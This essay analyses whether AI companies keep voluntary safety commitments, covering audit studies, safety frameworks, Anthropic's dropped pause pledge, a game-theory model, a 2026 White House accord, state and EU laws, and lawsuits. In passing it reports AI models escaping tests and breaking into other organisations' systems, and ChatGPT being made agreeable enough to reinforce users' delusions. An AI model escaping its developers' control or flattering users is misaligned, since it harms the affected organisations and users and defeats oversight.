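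Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

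The average score was 53%, or 52% in the abstract Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Scores also varied greatly between commitments.

| Promise | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Label AI-made sound and images, or help people identify them | 92% on average |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
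| Protect model weights | 17% on average, with 11 companies on zero |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 companies |
| Empower teams that work on trust and safety | 2 companies |
| Help citizens understand AI | No company |

(One passage in the paper gives 22.9% for protecting weights, but the scores it lists for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

Companies found it easiest to keep promises that already served their interests. Every company reported what its models could do, information it also uses to sell them. No company showed that it had kept the promise to help citizens understand the technology, which was one of the promises that most directly served the wider public.

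Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies' practices already fitted the commitments, so their higher average doesn't mean that signing early made them more careful.

### What a score of zero means

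A zero in this study means the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept the promise, not that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence. A company that kept 27 of the 30 promises but publicly documented only 15 of them would score 50%, the same as a company that kept and documented only those 15.

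Companies also have good reason to say little about how they protect model weights, since details would help a thief. Even so, Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments. The other companies could probably disclose as much without putting their weights at risk.

The scores can also overstate how well companies keep their commitments. Labelling AI-made content got the highest average partly because companies that don't make audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

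A company can also keep a promise badly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, found that Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders for reporting some flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, said the commitment was worded so vaguely that such a programme arguably complied. OpenAI had promised to test its models before release. It did test GPT-4o, but according to the Washington Post it rushed the tests through in a week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

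The study is therefore best read as a measure of how much a diligent outsider could verify, which was about half. That is a poor result for such public promises, but much of the fault lies in their design, which did not require anyone to report on them. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, fitted to what each company does, and followed by a public report, perhaps after six months. They especially want companies to report what they did that they would not have done without the commitments. Without that information, even a score of 100% might mean only that a company had promised to continue what it was already doing.

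### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. Each framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and in the extreme, the company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep its risks below them. The deadline for publication was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

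This promise is much easier to check. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed it and clearly broke it. The company still had no published framework when researchers stopped collecting evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) in June 2026.

Most of the best-known developers did publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%.

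A company that copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance of risk | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 39% | 17% |

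The gap is widest in governance. Companies have the least excuse there because banks have had risk officers and auditors for decades, whereas nobody knows exactly how to measure the danger from a new kind of model. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Many of the promises were also too vague to break. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on specifying how much risk it would accept. If a company tells an association of schools that it will "consider delaying homework tools as appropriate", it can briefly consider a delay, release the tools anyway and still keep its promise. If it instead promises that a tool will log every passage it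 writes for a pupil from 1 September, a teacher can check the next day whether it does.

The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Their criteria follow a standard that one of them, Siméon Campos, proposed with others, and a company might reasonably prefer a different one. Because they scored documents, a careful company with a vague policy would score lower than a careless one with a detailed policy. But outsiders have to rely on the written policies, which gave them little basis for predicting what a company would do.

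### The newest grades

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
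| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The three companies that failed were among the four that didn't answer the survey. They may be less careful than the others, or the graders may have had less evidence on which to give them credit.

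A company can get a good grade without keeping all its promises. Anthropic came first even though the graders criticised it for abandoning one of its best-known commitments. The graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also found frameworks that had weakened between versions. They warn that when a company doesn't list and explain its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

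### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's pledge is the easiest to track because the company has kept its old policies online. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards matched to a model's danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

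Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) stated the promise more directly, describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

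Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now centres on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models, a roadmap of safety work, and recommendations for the whole industry. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on commitments related to competitors, Anthropic makes a much narrower promise to delay development when it believes it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A company in a close race would seldom meet the first condition.

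Anthropic revised the policy several more times, reaching Version 3.1 in April and Version 3.4 in July, but did not restore the general pledge.

Anthropic said that it had learned a lot in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent. It also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

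The argument is serious. If Anthropic stopped for a year and less careful companies didn't, the world might get equally dangerous models with worse safeguards, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules. But Anthropic could have foreseen all of this in 2023, when it already had larger and richer rivals. A promise to pause is only worth making for times when the company would rather not pause, and a close race is the most obvious example.

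Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have stopped believing safety promises from any AI developer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. The original wording, "implicitly", was weaker than that. But people decide whether to trust or join a company partly based on what its staff tell them, and Anthropic benefited from the stronger interpretation while people believed it.

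Dropping the pledge hasn't made Anthropic reckless. In the first half of 2026 it restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The company can still hold back a product, but outsiders no longer have a rule they could point to if it decided not to.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google had already made parts of their frameworks depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was looser, stating that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies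 adopted similar ones, because the measures would protect society only if everyone relevant used them.

OpenAI's clause is better than Google's because it requires a specific triggering event and public disclosure. Google could have cited its clause at almost any time, since some rival always lacks a comparable safeguard. Anthropic's rule has a procedural check that the other two lack, because its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

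All these clauses are based on the idea that a company should consider how much danger it adds to what already exists. If a rival's model already gives instructions for growing a virus, a second model that does the same may make little difference. But small additions accumulate. Suppose the first model raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and each later model raises it by a tenth of a point. Ten later companies could each truthfully say they had added little risk, but together they would have added as much as the first. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry.

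### A game with two firms

A simple game shows why companies may abandon high standards even if they would all prefer them. Two firms each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard, such as three months of testing before every release. The first number in each cell shows how well Firm A does, and the second how well Firm B does.

| | Firm B keeps it | Firm B drops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm A keeps it** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
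| **Firm A drops it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B keeps its safeguard, Firm A gets 3 points by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it and launching first. If Firm B drops its safeguard, Firm A gets 1 point by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. Firm A therefore gains one point by dropping its safeguard whatever Firm B does, and the same is true for Firm B. Both drop their safeguards and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

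A penalty can change the result. Let *p* be the chance that somebody detects a firm dropping the safeguard, and *F* the penalty if they do. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, and dropping the safeguard gains one point, so a firm does better by keeping it only if

*p* × *F* > 1.

If outsiders catch one violation in five, the penalty has to be greater than 5, which is more than a firm can earn in any cell of the table. If auditors catch four in five, a penalty of just over 1.25 is enough, but the quality of the auditors makes no difference if the penalty is zero.

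Voluntary commitments tend to fail this test in one of two ways. A company that quietly skips a safeguard may never get caught, so *p* is low. A company that openly rewrites its policy will certainly be noticed, but the only penalty is criticism, so *F* is low. Anthropic openly rewrote its policy in February 2026 and lost the trust of some people who had admired it. Three months later, investors valued it at $965 billion. Nobody can know what the valuation would have been if it had kept its old pledge, but the penalty evidently wasn't crippling.

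Firms that play the game repeatedly can sometimes keep a safeguard without any outside penalty. Suppose each firm keeps its safeguard until the other drops it, and drops its own for good after that. A firm that drops first gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which equals *d* / (1 − *d*). This total is at least as large as the one-point gain when *d* is at least one half, so reasonably patient rivals can hold each other to a standard.

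This is also the best defence of clauses that depend on competitors, since under them a rival can't expect to keep its advantage for long. But the arrangement requires each firm to see what the other is doing, and a false rumour could end it. OpenAI's promise to confirm that the danger has changed is therefore useful. The arrangement also breaks down if a firm thinks the next model could decide the race, because later rounds then hardly matter.

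By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they supported having the option to slow down or pause. The Future of Life Institute describes their proposals as requiring several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. In the game, this would move the players from 2, 2 to 3, 3 without any of them risking a 1. The offer is sensible, but neither company promised to go first, and the proposals didn't say what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

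The game is a good description only when keeping a safeguard hurts a company more than it helps. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models without waiting for such an agreement. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems, so continuing had become risky for OpenAI itself, and the payoff for dropping a safeguard may have fallen below 4. Customers and employees may also reward a careful company enough to make keeping the safeguard the better choice. The table also counts only the two firms' gains and losses, so it omits the losses of people harmed by a model after both firms drop their testing.

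### The chemical industry's experience

The best evidence on promises without penalties comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. At the end of that decade the main American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow principles and codes on safety, pollution and dealing with local communities. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short, and at first it did not require outside certification of compliance.

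Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. They used the reports of toxic releases that US law had required from factories since the late 1980s. After adjusting for plant size and type of chemicals business, they found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members.

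This is probably because the companies that polluted more had the most to gain from sharing the group's good reputation, and nobody expelled them for failing to earn it. Careful members then had less reason to make an effort, since the public couldn't tell them apart from the rest.

One encouraging difference from Responsible Care is that there is no sign the worst AI developers rushed to join. In the White House study, the companies that signed first scored better than those that followed. But that study measured what companies had published about themselves. King and Lenox had data on actual pollution, which companies were legally required to report, and without it Responsible Care might have looked like a success. There is no comparable record of how often AI companies skip a test or override a safety team.

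### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems or escaped from tests, and polls showed that most Americans were worried.

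The accord is two pages long and has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems by themselves.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
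3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Mascellino reports that they accepted it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but said they were committed to them regardless. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

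The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A president can still publicly pressure a company that breaks its word, and Trump has been willing to do so on other subjects. It is uncertain whether he would do so here, because he opposes new AI legislation and the industry supports him financially. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation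 doesn't prove that anyone will treat OpenAI leniently, but it makes Trump an awkward enforcer of the accord.

At first the accord had no deadlines either. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
| --- | --- |
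| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

### Which defects the accord repairs

The external audit is an improvement on 2023. Wang and colleagues had to search company websites for signs that a promise had been kept. An auditor with company access can ask for the test results, interview the people who ran the tests, and find out whether the controls stopped anything. Competent auditors should greatly raise the chance of catching a company that drops a safeguard.

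The deadlines also make the commitments easier to check. On 1 January 2027 anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company that can't answer will have missed the deadline. The 2023 promise to "empower" trust and safety teams had no such simple test. The commitments also suit the companies better than in 2023, when firms that hardly developed models of their own promised to protect model weights. All six companies making the new commitments build models, though Nvidia mainly sells chips.

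The dates are less demanding than they look. Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no audit a year later. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before minimum standards are due for the controls the auditors will check. That may work well if the auditors help write demanding standards, but it may also mean that each company writes standards it already meets. The companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

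The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company sets a rule that its models must refuse 90% of requests for help with a cyberattack. An auditor who measures 91% would have to report that the control works, without judging whether 90% is good enough, which is probably the more important question. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could answer that question, but it doesn't exist yet.

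The accord doesn't guarantee public evidence. Its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the public will learn what they found only if the company decides to publish it or a law requires it to. This also weakens the penalty for a bad audit, because customers and investors who don't know about it can't respond by leaving the company or selling their shares.

Rivals outside the agreement also remain a problem. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but didn't sign this accord, and no Chinese developer signed it either. If one of the six decides that a control is too expensive, it can make the same argument Anthropic made about its pause, and nothing in the accord stops it. The six have at least agreed to the same four layers, so each knows better what the others are supposed to do. Patient rivals need that knowledge to hold each other to a standard.

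The 2026 accord also covers fewer of the people affected by AI. The 2023 commitments included research on bias and privacy, protection for children, labels for AI-made images, and training for students and workers. Companies often kept these commitments poorly, but a school or a parents' group could at least cite them. The 2026 accord is about models that help with attacks or carry them out, so it contains nothing that an association of schools worried about undetectable AI-written homework could hold a company to.

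In terms of the two-firm game, the accord raises *p* and leaves *F* close to zero. If an auditor told a company's board that its controls didn't work, the board could order repairs or replace the auditor. Replacing the auditor would break the company's moral promise to the president, but the accord sets no further consequence.

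## Laws and lawsuits that make company promises enforceable

The White House accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. The law can supply one by giving someone outside the company the power to fine, sue or stop it. A promise can become a legal duty in four main ways, which protect different people.

Suppose a company advertises that its homework tool logs every passage it writes for a pupil, then quietly turns the log off. If a statute required the company to publish a logging policy and follow it, a regulator could fine the company for the breach alone. Consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a regulator could also sue the company for misleading schools that bought the tool for its log. In many states, the schools could sue too.

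Securities law protects investors. If the company's shares fell when the truth came out, people who had bought them could sue for their losses, but the schools would get nothing.

A company can also agree to conditions with a regulator, usually to settle a case or win approval, as OpenAI did in its memorandum with California. Such conditions bind only that company, but breaking them can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to privacy conditions with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking them.

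### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 makes company promises enforceable by statute. It applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. Most of its duties, including the requirement to have a safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the larger companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using their own models internally. With each new model, a company must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and of how far outsiders were involved. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe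 what kind of information it removed and why.

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The public can't request these. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, without naming companies.

Before 2026, a company that skipped a safety test it had promised usually broke no law. A company now breaks the law if it fails to publish or report required information, misleads people about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. A misleading statement isn't a violation if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

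SB 53's rules on incidents are much narrower. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most incidents count only if they injure someone or meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. The models that escaped from OpenAI's tests in 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

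### New York and the European Union

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks |
| What they publish or report | Framework and model reports; incidents within 15 days | Framework; incidents within 72 hours | Framework and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
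| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; the Act's timetable allows fines from August 2026 |

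New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the changes cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. As in California, members of the public can't sue under the act.

New York gave its financial regulator broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This power may matter more than the fines because the regulator may be able to specify what a company's framework should contain, while California's attorney general mostly has to enforce whatever the company wrote.

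The EU's AI Act requires a company whose model poses systemic risks to assess and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whatever the company has promised. Signing the voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria. Meta didn't sign, but it still has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

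Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that hacked outside organisations. It adds that legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly governs models on the European market, and the models that escaped at OpenAI were unreleased.

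The US federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

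An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one, and a judge can strike one down, but Congress had passed no general AI law by the midterm elections of November 2026. Democrats won control of Congress in those elections while stressing the need to regulate AI, so a federal law that cancels the states' rules without replacing them is now less likely. SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with federal incident rules in place of its own, if the federal rules are at least as strict.

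### When a $1 million fine matters

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.006% of that, or eight minutes of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at that quarter's pace.

A $1 million fine can't make a company delay an important model. If waiting a week for a promised safety test would cost $50 million, the company would save $49 million by releasing the model without the test and paying the fine. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied its penalties to the cost of the computing used to train the model. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum fines would have been $100 million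 and $300 million.

A small fine can still work when compliance is cheap and violations are easy to spot. If a model report costs $200,000 to prepare and a company expects a $1 million fine for omitting it, the company does better to publish whenever the chance of getting caught is above one in five. Anyone can see that a report is missing from a website, so the company would almost certainly be caught. SB 53 should therefore be quite good at getting companies to publish documents, but much worse at making them follow the expensive parts.

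The total penalty could exceed $1 million, because the limit applies to each violation and the law doesn't specify how to count them. If a company skips a promised test for 30 models, a court might find 30 violations. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies word their frameworks so vaguely that it isn't clear what counts as violating one.

A violation can expose a company to more than a fine. Skipping a promised test can now be illegal, which gives shareholders a better case against directors who failed to monitor the risk. Employees who manage severe risks are legally protected if they report the violation. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so a company that pays a fine may still be sued over the same conduct.

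Those lawsuits can involve far more money than SB 53's penalties. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, 18,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

Investors can also bring large claims. Buyers in a US public offering can sue over an important false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company lied on purpose. If investors bought 100 million shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83, and the price fell to $63 because a claim about safety testing turned out to be false, they would lose $2 billion. Ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI's shares are publicly traded, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

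### The cases against AI companies

The main cases rely on laws that are much older than frontier AI.

| Case | Legal theory | What it seeks | State of play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | Unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | Documents and testimony, possibly before a lawsuit | The FTC sent its demands on 14 October 2026 |
| Inquiry into OpenAI by 42 state attorneys general | Possible violations involving user safety, data and children | Company records | New York served a subpoena in June 2026; OpenAI said it was cooperating |
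| Eight states against OpenAI | Breach of state consumer protection laws | Fines, and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values | The states sued in eight separate courts in October 2026 |
| Florida against OpenAI | Deceptive and unfair trade practices | A ban on developing new models without outside oversight | The judge had not ruled on the ban by mid-November 2026 |
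| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits against five AI companies | Unfair competition and public nuisance | A halt to developing more advanced models | The groups sued on 12 November 2026; there was no reported ruling by the next day |

The FTC's inquiry began in the summer of 2026 but became public on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With both the marketing and the safety records, the agency could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

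The FTC's independence is hard to judge because it co-operates with the White House. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's AI task force, which is supervising the voluntary accord. This could help enforce the accord, because the government could use legal powers against a company that lied about keeping its promises. It also means the president's enthusiasm for enforcement may determine how far the inquiry goes.

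The inquiry by 42 attorneys general depends less on one politician's preferences. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) lists New York's demands, which include records on advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, and the treatment of children and older people. These records concern everyday harms that SB 53 and the accord don't cover. An inquiry proves nothing by itself, but attorneys general can use it to get documents that parents or schools could not obtain on their own.

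The eight states that sued OpenAI in October say the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then let it reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups were among the best in the industry, and that policies should apply to every AI company. The states also want a ban on self-improving models, which is harder to connect to the harms they describe. A judge who agrees that ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice could order better safeguards for teenagers without deciding how OpenAI should do its research.

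Florida's request for a ban has a similar problem. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The company can end that pause when it likes, but it would need a judge's permission to get out of a court order.

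California's own case started with the Hugging Face break-in. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued OpenAI in mid-November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, which means conduct that interferes with the public's health, safety or property. SB 53's incident rules did not cover the break-in, but the attorney general could still sue OpenAI over it.

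Customers, like investors, can win most easily when they sue over specific statements. In a smaller case, customers accused Anthropic of misleading them about how much they could use the expensive versions of Claude. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let the case continue. Advertising about usage is specific enough to check, because a customer can count messages and compare the total with what was advertised.

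### The suit by Public Citizen and its allies

In the most ambitious of these cases, the nonprofits are asking a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They allege that five practices are unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits' lawsuit is also a rare attempt by outsiders to enforce the public's interests themselves. Outsiders can't sue under SB 53 or over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance different interests. California's unfair competition law does let private groups sue, but only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme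 Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits have a reasonable chance of meeting this first requirement.

The plaintiffs are less likely to get the ban they want. A single judge would have to rule that the main business of five large companies is unlawful, even though legislators who looked at that business have mostly asked for reports. The judge would also have to define which models were too advanced and supervise the ban for years. An order against a specific practice, such as testing hacking agents on computers connected to the internet, would be far easier to justify and enforce.

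The complaint relies heavily on warnings from the companies' own leaders. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. If such statements help plaintiffs win, company lawyers will advise executives to stop making them. The public would then know less about what the people building AI fear.

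Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. A company could therefore face one lawsuit for refusing to slow down and another for agreeing with its competitors to do so. A statute that required or permitted a joint pause would remove this problem.

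### Will companies promise less?

Penalties for broken promises give companies a reason to make weaker ones. Suppose two companies release similar models without an outside test. If the first had promised in its framework to get one and the second had promised only to "consider" it, the first has violated SB 53 and the second has not, even though they did the same thing.

Companies can change their promises. Under SB 53, a company that makes a major change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to be good. Even if Anthropic's old pledge to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could have legally dropped it in February 2026.

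A company might also put its cautious promises in the framework the law requires and its ambitious ones in a separate voluntary policy. OpenAI already has one voluntary document and one on legal compliance. SB 53 limits this tactic by forbidding a company to make false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, though a company that says nothing can't violate this ban.

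There is little sign so far that SB 53 has caused companies to weaken their commitments. Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April made parts of their frameworks depend on rivals' conduct, months before the law passed. Anthropic dropped its pledge eight weeks after the law took effect, but it blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation, and a possible $1 million fine can hardly have been decisive. Consumer and securities cases give companies more reason to retreat, because a careless promise could cost them billions.

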